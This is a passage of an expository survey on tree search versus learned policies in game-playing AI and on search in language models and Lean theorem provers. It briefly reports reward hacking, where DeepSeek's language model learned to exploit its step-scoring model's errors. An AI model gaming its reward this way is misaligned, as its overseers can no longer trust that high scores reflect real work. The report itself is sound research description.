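StarCraft II is another real-time game, in which players build an economy and command armies. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's networks to imitate human games, then trained them in a league of many versions, some of which learned to beat specific opponents in the league. According to Google DeepMind (2019), AlphaStar played on the official server with the same maps and conditions as humans. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races, and ranked above 99.8% of players. Up to 0.2% of ranked players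 could still have been above it, so the result does not show that AlphaStar could beat the best players.

### Generals.io

In the two-player version of Generals.io, each player starts from a home square, called the general, on a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares. Players gain units from the squares they own and win by capturing the opponent's general. They see only their own squares and the neighbouring ones, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many units each side has. Both players move at the same time, every half second.

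Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer with 15.35 million parameters, about a tenth as many as OpenAI Five's network. Its input includes the visible board, a record of earlier observations, and the opponent's land and army totals over the last 512 turns. It assigns probabilities to nine actions for every square: passing, or sending either half the units or all but one in any of four directions.

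The training method was simpler than OpenAI's. The network learned through PPO, playing only against its current version, without human games to copy. The only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A network that starts with random moves almost never captures a distant general, so it would have had hardly any wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore placed the generals 2 to 6 steps apart at first and widened the gap in stages to 17 to 28 steps, moving to the next stage each time the network won at least 60% of its games against a random player.

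They also made two changes to standard self-play that needed little extra computation. In each round of training, the network learned only from the quarter of moves whose results differed most from its predictions. This doubled the number of rounds completed in a given time. For play, they used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds. After the early part of training, the averaged network was 65 Elo points stronger on average than the latest one, though the advantage had shrunk to 32 points by the end.

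Training took seven days on four H200 graphics processors. The finished network then played on the game's public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026, using two accounts. One of them finished first in each of the ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. The table shows its results, with the games against the two highest-rated humans extended to 20 September:

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
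|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 877 | 192 | 82.0% |
| Humans rated 100 or higher | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |
| Human.exe (hand-written program) | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| zero v3 (earlier learned program) | 22 | 1 | 95.7% |

Players regard Mithraaaa as the best human player of all time. By the Elo formula, the program's scores against Mithraaaa and shimatetsu correspond to rating leads of about 180 and 100 points. The result against shimatetsu is less certain, since a player equal to shimatetsu would do at least that well about 3% of the time. Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 ladder games in six ways, and the program came first each time. It was very probably better than any human on the ladder, though the best humans could still win a quarter to a third of their games against it.

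Human.exe is the only opponent in the table known to rely on hand-written planning. Each turn it goes through about thirty kinds of plan in a fixed order and uses the first that applies. It uses optimisation algorithms to work out routes and combinations of moves, and it tracks where hidden armies could be. Its 13 losses show that a learned policy can beat elaborate hand-written planning, but they don't show how much adding search would improve the learned policy.

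The network also seems to have learned to estimate where the hidden general is. Straka and colleagues examined one of its attention heads, which control which parts of the input the network combines. After the two sides had met but before the enemy general was visible, this head focused most strongly on the correct 3 × 3 block of squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The analysis doesn't establish that the network uses this estimate to choose its moves.

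### Why these programs did not search

These games differ a lot from chess and Go. The table leaves out StarCraft II, which shares Dota 2's real-time play and hidden map. The action counts for Stratego and Generals.io include moves that are illegal in a given position.

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 | Stratego | Generals.io |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | 0.13 seconds | Several seconds | 0.5 seconds |
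| Possible actions | About 35 | About 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 per hero | 3,600 | Up to 4,761 |
| Decisions per game | About 80 | About 150 | About 20,000 | Often hundreds | About 730 |
| Hidden from each player | Nothing | Nothing | Much of the map | Ranks of enemy pieces | Much of the map |
| Simulating the game | Fast | Fast | Slow | Fast | Fast |

No straightforward search method was feasible during a game of Dota 2. If each of five heroes has 8,000 possible actions, their team has 8,000⁵ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, before counting the other team's actions. A policy network could narrow these to a few promising ones, as AlphaZero's does in chess, but the program would still have to simulate what happens next. In training, the game engine ran at about half its normal speed, and at that rate simulating one ten-second continuation would take about 20 seconds. A single game could have run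 faster, since OpenAI chose that speed to run more games at once, but a useful search would have had to try many continuations in 0.13 seconds.

In Generals.io, by contrast, search looks feasible, but Straka and colleagues do not report trying it. Their simulator can run 42.8 million turns per second on one H200 graphics processor when it plays many games in parallel. The network took 32 milliseconds of each half-second turn on a laptop without a graphics processor, which leaves time for about 14 more runs. That is too few for much of a search, but a graphics processor could do many more.

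The lightest search that Sokota and colleagues tested in Stratego took about a quarter of a second per move, so something similar might fit into a turn of Generals.io. The search would need to generate plausible versions of the hidden map and account for both players moving at once. The program's success shows that search is unnecessary for beating the best humans at Generals.io, but whether search would make the program stronger is untested.

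To show that search adds nothing, researchers must compare the same network with and without it. Search adds nothing to Jones's best Hex networks on a 9×9 board because they already play perfectly without it. Nobody has shown anything similar for the much larger games in the table.

### Stratego with and without search

Stratego allows a more direct check, because developers have built strong programs both with and without search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, whose designers considered search infeasible because the game has so much hidden information. They therefore used self-play to train a policy that chooses moves from its observations, without an explicit model of the opponent's pieces.

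Ordinary self-play can go round in circles in games with hidden information, as each strategy gives way to another that beats it. DeepNash avoids this with a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics, which changes a player's reward for choosing action a to

reward − 0.2 · log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

where π(a) is the action's current probability and π_ref(a) its probability in a fixed reference policy. If training has raised an action from 30% to 60%, choosing it costs 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14, compared with a reward of 1 for winning the game. The opponent's reward goes up by the same amount. This pull towards the reference policy makes training settle down. The policy it settles on then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In its exact form, the method provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while DeepNash's neural network only approximates it.

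DeepNash did use a little explicit search. A filter looked two moves ahead and removed a move if its outcome seemed clearly worse than the current position, even under the most favourable assumptions about the opponent's hidden pieces. The filter affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns in its matches against humans, and it made no significant difference when DeepNash played against a version without the filter.

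In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and came third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. Sokota and colleagues argue that these results overstate its strength. Most Stratego players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

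In 2025 Ataraxos, which searches before each move, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful active Stratego player. The obstacle to using search in 2022 was therefore the methods available then, rather than the game itself.

The difference between the two programs may not be due to search alone, because Ataraxos was also trained differently. Its developers began with large updates and a strong penalty that kept the policy varied, then reduced both together during training. They trained it on about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Both won at least 97% of their games against the same five older programs, so those results do not show which is stronger either.

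A rough calculation suggests that better training was probably enough for Ataraxos to beat the best human at Stratego without search. Its score of 85% against Niemeijer corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, and search added 123 points in its developers' tests. The remaining lead of about 180 points would predict a score of about 74% without search. Elo is an imperfect measure for Stratego and 20 games is a small sample, but the estimate is supported by results in Barrage, the shorter version of the game, where Ataraxos's network beat Niemeijer without search.

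## Evidence of look-ahead inside trained networks

A network that plays without explicit search might still look ahead within its own layers. Leela's chess networks could predict the moves a search would choose by recognising patterns, such as a typical sacrifice near the enemy king, or by calculating some of the lines themselves. If they calculate lines, the network already does part of the search, and MCTS extends it.

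Look-ahead here means using a likely future move to choose the present one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search more narrowly, as generating several possible plans, predicting their results and selecting the best. A network could therefore look ahead along a single sequence of moves without searching.

### Three ways to look inside a network

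*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's T82 network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without MCTS. In one of the paper's positions, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4, the third half-move. The network receives only the starting position as input, but if it looks ahead, some of its calculation should concern the rook's arrival on h4.

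At every layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Researchers use three main methods to find out what these numbers do:

- Probing: they train a small, simple model to predict something from the activations, such as the square where the third half-move will land. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.
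- Activation patching: they change the position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the network no longer prefers the knight move. They then run the network on the original position but copy in the activations for one square, such as h4, from the changed one. If the knight move's probability drops sharply, the network was relying on information stored for that square.
- Ablation: they set part of the calculation to zero, such as the link that carries information from h4 to g6, and measure how the network's choice changes.

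### A future move in Leela's layers

A strong player can handle many positions without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for hard ones. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move. They dropped every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, and every puzzle that T82 failed, which left about 22,500. To choose the changed positions for patching, they generated many small random changes and kept those that strongly affected T82 but hardly affected the weaker network. Such changes probably matter for tactical reasons that can't be recognized from simple patterns.

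In the example, patching h6, the square the team had changed, had the largest effect in the early layers. Patching h4 had the largest effect in the middle layers, and patching g6, where the knight lands, had the largest effect in the last layers. The average over all the puzzles showed the same pattern. About two-thirds of the way through the network, patching the third half-move's square lowered the winning move's odds enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 less relevant squares in each puzzle would, on average, reduce 50% to only about 37%.

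The team also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third half-move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing this one link, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

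Other heads each follow the movement of one type of piece. If the third half-move is a rook move, the "rook heads" could help work out what the rook would attack from its new square. When the team blocked information from leaving that square through the heads for the type of piece that had moved there, the odds fell by a similar amount or more in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

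A simple probe, given the square where the first half-move lands, predicted where the third would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

The 92% figure comes from difficult puzzles that Leela solved and that have only one good line, so it does not mean that Leela looks ahead in 92% of positions. The patching and ablation experiments are stronger evidence than the probe because they changed what the network would play. But they don't show how it found the rook move, since a network that had learned this mating pattern from thousands of similar games might also store something important on h4.

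The opponent's reply had surprisingly little direct effect in these tests. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of the puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square where the first half-move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, and the evidence for look-ahead was weaker in the others. The team tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so the results neither support nor rule out search.

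*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined whether the same network looks further ahead. In most types of puzzle that were long enough, patching the fifth half-move's square affected the network's choice of first move. A probe predicted the seventh half-move's square poorly, but better than it did with a random network. The head that Jenner and colleagues found also carried information back from the fifth half-move, and it responded to the same patterns of squares early and late in a line, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate one for each distance.

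Cruz tested 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability about evenly between two first moves. Disturbing the information about a later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, which is some evidence that the network compares the two lines. Because the puzzles were chosen to have two good moves, the result doesn't show how many lines the network compares in ordinary positions. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

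### Winning moves that later layers reject

A network can find a winning line internally and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek switched off the later layers of T82 and read a move from the activations of the last layer left on. On the rating scale used for the searchless networks, T82 scored 1,082 with 11 of its 15 layers, 1,670 with 14 and 2,268 with all 15.

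The complete network was much stronger than its middle layers, but it failed many puzzles that they had solved. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the team collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 solved ones. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ended in checkmate in nearly half. In 68.3% of them, the network chose a quiet move instead.

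The middle layers might have found some of these moves by luck, because they tend to favour aggressive moves and 76.9% of the winning moves were checks. The team therefore repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead. Probes could read out the third half-move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. The team also cut the link from the third half-move's square to the first one's in puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. After the cut, the winning move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Look-ahead contributed to some of the solutions, but in other cases a preference for checks may have been enough.

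The likely cause of the rejections is a preference for safe play. The team used terms from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation to measure how each layer's favoured moves would affect king safety and threats. Later layers put more weight on safety. The team then shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The modified network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its score on a general set of 10,000 rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. But it also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. The shift therefore made the network's play bolder in general, so the result doesn't prove that caution caused each rejection.

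Search would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes. When the team ran the search that produces Leela's training data, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network had therefore failed to reproduce its training target, probably because such positions are very rare in training games. Even a search one move deep would usually have exposed the error, since in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles the network's value output rated the position after the winning move above the one after the move it chose.

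The last layer also affects how much search the full engine needs. With enough simulations, Leela finds the forgotten moves, but it would need fewer simulations if it took its move probabilities from the previous layer. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer reduces the number of simulations needed.

Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that their self-play training helped partly by reversing such rejections, since the right move was often the network's second choice. They did not test this directly, and their network was larger than T82.

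### How a stronger network compares moves

Lin, Jin and colleagues examined that larger network, called BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated each part of it with a large set of features, only 30 of which are active on a square at a time. Many features have a plain meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square along its row". By switching features off, the team could trace which ones made a particular move more or less likely.

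In one position, White could give mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, protected by a bishop on d3. The network gave this move only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture with 35.8%. The team then made several changes:

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the bishop's input to three features on h7 | 23.4% |
| Push those three features past zero | 0.7% |
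| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Switch off the feature that detects the g2 pawn | 90.6% |

The network was therefore using the relevant facts that the bishop covers h7 and the rook does not. The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, but it made the network give too much weight to defense. This is a single case, though it is consistent with the excessive caution found in T82.

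The team also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of BT4's top two moves across many positions. On average the two sets overlapped by only 7%, and by 14% when both moves started from the same square. Features behind the same move affected one another strongly, but affected those behind the rival move much less. BT4 therefore seems to assess rival moves side by side, using mostly separate calculations. A search also compares moves, but these results don't show that BT4 works out a line of replies for each one. Many of the features describe attacks and defences that already exist on the board.

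### Plans in Sokoban agents

Leela's networks learned from search, so they had a planner to imitate. The strongest evidence of internal planning comes from agents that learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by trial and reward, without search or a supplied model of the game. Their network, DRC, is recurrent, meaning it carries a hidden state from one move to the next. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

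Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The team then made the agent wait for five moves before acting, while its network kept running. During the wait, the predicted routes came closer to what the agent later did. In training, the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode its plans well.

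The team also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then added activations meaning "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of the levels, and in a separate set it pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. This is much better evidence than reading out a plan, because the agent carried out the plan the researchers had written into it. But the levels were simple and handmade.

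Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested the same design on harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 moves in advance. Six thinking steps at the start raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, mainly because the agent was less likely to push the first box too early and block the others. The agent had also learned to gain computing time by sometimes walking in circles near the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of this early circling. The agent can therefore calculate for longer on a hard level, which a chess transformer cannot do within a single evaluation.

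Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The hidden state consists of 96 channels, each of them a grid that matches the board. In 59 channels the numbers represent routes. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

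1. It marks short pieces of route next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. At walls and other obstacles it produces negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can form.
4. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To check the last step, the team set up a level with two equally good routes and removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels. Both routes then stayed active.

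Editing the channels directly also revealed a weakness of probes. The table gives the share of edits that redirected the agent:

| What the edit changed | Probe's accuracy (F1 score) | Edits made through the probe | Direct edits to the channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Direction of the agent's own steps | 72.3% | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The probe for the agent's steps was fairly accurate, but editing through it rarely worked. According to the 2025 paper, the probes relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan. The agent's planned steps also matter only when it is not pushing a box, which lowered both scores in the bottom row.

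Whether the agent searches is less clear. In 2024 the team concluded, with low confidence, that it did not, because they found no sign that it gave each plan a value. The mechanism they described a year later is closer to search, since it has competing routes and a way of choosing between them. But the agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first, not because it calculates the length of each one.

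The 2025 paper also describes the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. This description depends on treating the numbers in the route channels as a kind of value, although they do not reflect the reward lost with each step.

Sokoban has no opponent, so a network can plan a route from both ends without accounting for an opponent's replies. Hamrick and colleagues found that search after training helped little in Sokoban. Internal planning may be one reason, though they tested a different network.

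### Depth compared with an engine's tree

T82's internal look-ahead is shallower and much narrower than an engine's search tree. The evidence for it is clear for the third half-move, varies with the type of puzzle for the fifth and is weak for the seventh, while Deep Fritz already searched 17 to 18 half-moves deep on average in the middle game in 2006. The evidence also covers only one or two lines, whereas even a search of 800 simulations evaluates hundreds of positions. T82 could look somewhat further ahead than the evidence shows, because these methods detect only information stored where the researchers looked for it.

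Leela's networks can play out many forced mates in five, but this doesn't prove that they look all nine half-moves ahead. The network gets a new position after every reply, and it may choose the first move simply because it looks promising.

A network with more layers would not necessarily look more half-moves ahead. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players of whatever rating it receives as input. Raising that rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the calculation behind certain knight forks 0.88 layers deeper on average. If later layers handled later moves, mates in three might be expected to shift further than mates in one. Compared with the best other move in the same position, mates in three shifted by 0.12 layers and mates in one by 0.15, a difference within the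 margin of error. This evidence is indirect because Litman measured how the calculation shifted between layers as the rating rose, not how far ahead the network looked.

The Sokoban agent's plans are far longer, but their length is also limited. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the agent to larger boards and tested it on simple zigzag levels with one long path. It solved levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. The team later multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept long routes from fading and let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level. Explicit search avoids this fading because it stores each position exactly.

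## Search around and inside language models

A chess network has to do any internal look-ahead within a fixed number of layers. A language model can also work through several possibilities in writing before it answers, because it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and everything it has written becomes input for the next one. A separate program can also call the model many times and build a search tree from its outputs, as AlphaZero does with its network.

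### One model, two kinds of search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both approaches with the same model, MAV. MAV is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of DeepMind's Gemini language models. They trained it only on games of chess, Chess960, Hex and Connect Four written out as text. The chess data contained 3.1 billion positions, with Stockfish's scores for the moves.

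Given a position and a move, MAV outputs the new position, the legal moves and an estimated winning chance for each. It can therefore replace both the code that applies the game's rules and the evaluation function. It gave the correct new position almost every time on chess puzzles, and 99.6% of the time on randomly generated boards unlike any in real games.

For external search, a program runs MCTS and gets everything it needs from MAV. The search concentrates on the five moves with the highest estimated values, but keeps a 5% share of the probability for all legal moves. If MAV's output is garbled, the search avoids that position from then on. The ratings below come from a tournament against Stockfish at various strengths:

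| Simulations per move | Chess rating | Gain over no search | Seconds per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | | |
| 100 | 2988 | 65 | 40 |
| 250 | 3088 | 165 | 114 |
| 500 | 3131 | 208 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 234 | 378 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 286 | 729 |

Without search, MAV was about as strong as the ChessBench transformer, which scored 2926 in the same tournament. From 100 simulations to 2,000, each doubling added about 50 rating points, close to what Braun's small chess network gained in its larger searches and far less than KataGo gained in Go. The absolute ratings mean less than the differences between them, because Schultz and colleagues fitted them to a rating list for fast games. MAV's longest searches took 12 minutes per move, while Stockfish had two seconds.

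Search helped in the other games too. In Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 points and 1,000 added 401. In Hex, where an ordinary program supplied the rules, 500 simulations added 335. These three gains slightly overstate the benefit of search, because the version without search used a cruder way of reading MAV's scores, which had performed about 50 points worse in chess.

For internal search, the team trained MAV further on search trees written out as text. Each example lists a position's best moves and their values, follows some of those moves into new positions, and carries the resulting values back to the starting position by minimax. The prompt sets the depth and the number of moves to examine. MAV then writes the whole tree and its final choice in a single call, without an external program. In a test on 5,980 positions, 99.6% of the trees had the requested shape.

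This version also played better as the tree grew, up to four moves per position and two levels of look-ahead. In one example, MAV's first estimates favoured the wrong move, and it found the only winning move after writing out three lines one step further. People designed this procedure, but the network learned to carry it out without any outside program running it, so it is not explicit search.

MAV is designed like a language model, but it cannot hold a conversation, and its training depended on engines that could score billions of positions. Dionisopoulos and colleagues instead tried teaching chess to a general language model with 7 billion parameters. One of their datasets described alpha-beta searches in English sentences, including the reasons for skipping moves. Training on it alone made the model worse, probably because the text had many stock phrases and relatively few moves and scores.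 The model learned more from bare lists of best moves or best lines of play. Writing out a search can therefore help or hurt, and the result seems to depend on how compact the format is and whether the model already knows the game.

### Why text is harder to search

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a language model roughly as DeepMind had trained AlphaZero. It describes the attempt in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The team prompted a model to divide its solutions into marked steps and ran MCTS over the steps, guided by a value model. They then trained both models on the questions, paired with the answers the search had found, and repeated the cycle. They could not get the models to keep improving at a large scale.

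One difficulty was the number of possible next steps. A chess position has about 35 legal moves. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, the same as Plaat's estimate for the number of chess positions. Most of those strings are nonsense, but far too many sensible ones remain to search. DeepSeek therefore limited how many continuations the search could add at each point, which sometimes left the search stuck among poor solutions. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of proposing the step it needs. Eight samples then have about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of including that step. If they miss it, searching more deeply below those eight cannot recover it.

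Ordinary text also has no exact simulator. Chess code produces the correct position after every move, but no program can reliably determine what follows from a sentence in an argument, or whether the sentence is true. A search over text can therefore explore many continuations of a mistaken step without detecting the error.

Evaluation is less reliable for the same reason. AlphaGo's value network improved with each round of training, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this for half-finished solutions. The team also tried a model that scored each reasoning step, but found it hard to define a step and to decide whether one was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps by hand. The language model also learned to exploit the scoring model's errors, a problem called reward hacking.

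DeepSeek reports that MCTS could improve a language model's answers after training if a value model guided it, but its attempt to use AlphaZero's cycle of search and training failed.

### Reasoning learned without a tree

DeepSeek's successful method was simpler. To train a model called R1-Zero, the team used questions with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question and received a reward for a correct answer in the required format. Training then compared each solution with the others:

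advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and a correct one earns 1 point. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so correct solutions have an advantage of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. This method needs no value model, search tree or judgement about individual steps.

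During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work, dropped failed approaches and tried others. At one stage, the word "wait" suddenly became more common. This behavior resembles a search that abandons one line and returns to an earlier point, but nobody wrote rules for when to turn back or stop.

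The finished model, R1, also writes more on harder problems. On a set of competition problems, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

Accuracy, length and checking increased together in this experiment, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from checking. A model's written reasoning may not determine its answer. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a chess model to name the best move immediately, then applied reinforcement learning. It played well, but its written reasoning contradicted its moves. A model first trained on whole lines of play was about as strong, and its reasoning matched its moves.

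The method also depended on a capable starting model. In DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller models, AIME scores did not improve meaningfully because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Distillation worked better for small models, as it had for chess networks. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%.

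### AlphaProof: tree search with a proof checker

Formal mathematics removes one of the obstacles that DeepSeek met. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, users prove theorems with short commands called tactics. Lean applies each tactic and returns either an error or an exact list of what remains to be proved. A small, trusted part of the program checks the finished proof. Like the rules of chess, Lean therefore determines the result of each move and whether the goal has been reached, so Google DeepMind could keep AlphaZero's design for its proof-finding program, AlphaProof.

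*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. A 3-billion-parameter transformer proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. The tree search uses nearly the same formula as AlphaZero to choose which branch to follow. When it reaches a new state, it samples several tactics from the network, discards those that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state.

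Lean does not reduce the number of possible tactics, so AlphaProof samples more of them at states that the search visits often. If N is the number of visits and n the number of times it has already sampled there, it samples again whenever

n ≤ C · N^α

where C and α are constants. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, it would have sampled about 10 times after 100 visits. A promising state can therefore get past the limit that trapped DeepSeek's search.

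Unlike chess games, proofs can also split into parts that must all be proved. Proving "P and Q" requires proving both P and Q, while a single goal needs only one successful tactic. AlphaProof marks states that split this way and gives them the value of their hardest unproved part, much as minimax uses the lowest score when the opponent is to move. It also favours the hardest part when choosing where to search, since proofs of the other parts are useless if that one fails.

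AlphaProof has no real opponent, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. It grows one search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of its budget. It never commits to a tactic, unlike AlphaZero, which has to play a move and wait for a reply.

Search also supplied the training data. AlphaProof attempted to prove or disprove about 80 million statements, most of which another model had translated from ordinary language into Lean. Its network learned only from the steps of proofs that Lean had verified. As the network improved, it needed less search. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not do even with far more simulations.

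The table gives the share of problems solved after training. The Olympiad set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, then search | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, then search | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

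Searching 360 times as long added 10.5 percentage points on Olympiad problems and 11.5 on Putnam problems. For the last two rows, the team generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained the network on them before trying the original again. This method solved many more problems, but even the smaller training budget was 100 times that of the longest search. The results do not show whether plain search would have done as well with the same computing power.

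At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after experts had translated them into Lean. Each solution took two to three days of extra training and search. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and the combined score reached silver-medal level. Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that reasoning models later earned a gold medal.

### Searching in larger steps

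*Aristotle* (2025) describes another Olympiad-level Lean program that kept MCTS over individual tactics, in which one model supplies both the tactics and the value. For larger tasks, its developers placed this search inside a broader reasoning process. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), theorem-proving systems now differ mainly in how much each branch of the tree adds, from a single tactic to a sketch of a whole proof.

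Larger steps make the tree smaller but require more from the model. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the steps are lemmas, or intermediate results. The model outlines a proof as a set of lemmas, proves the manageable ones and divides the others further. It also judges whether each lemma can be proved, and the system backs up when the model judges that one can't. *IneqAgent* (2026) proves inequalities by running MCTS over lemmas, with Lean labeling each new state as open, failed or solved.

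*Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a system that searches over complete proofs. Two models each write a proof, and the system repeatedly repairs the better attempt. A language model accepts or rejects each repair. After several rounds without progress, the system has both models write new proofs.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that by early 2026, programs that write whole proofs were ahead of those that search line by line on the public ranking for Putnam problems. Tree search over tactics is therefore not necessary, although an exact checker makes it possible. But the ranking compares programs with different models and budgets, so it does not establish which method is better for a given model. The line between the two groups is also blurred. Hilbert, one of the whole-proof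 programs, first tries to prove a theorem directly. If that fails, it writes a sketch and works on each intermediate goal separately, which also produces a tree, but of goals instead of tactics.

### Longer reasoning, more samples or a tree

Outside formal proofs, developers can spend extra computation on longer reasoning, several independent answers or tree search. They can choose among independent answers by taking the most common one (majority voting) or by using a test to pick the best.

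Few studies compare methods fairly, with the same model and the same amount of computation. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes research on tree search as fragmented and calls for a standard way to report how much computation each method uses. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that studies disagree on whether repeatedly improving one answer works better than independent sampling when both use the same amount of computation.

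DeepSeek compared long reasoning with voting by counting tokens. On competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote 8,793 tokens per problem on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no such training, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Sixteen answers from GPT-4o come to about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used, yet voting among them barely improved its score. The results on AIME 2024 show the same pattern:

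| Model and method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
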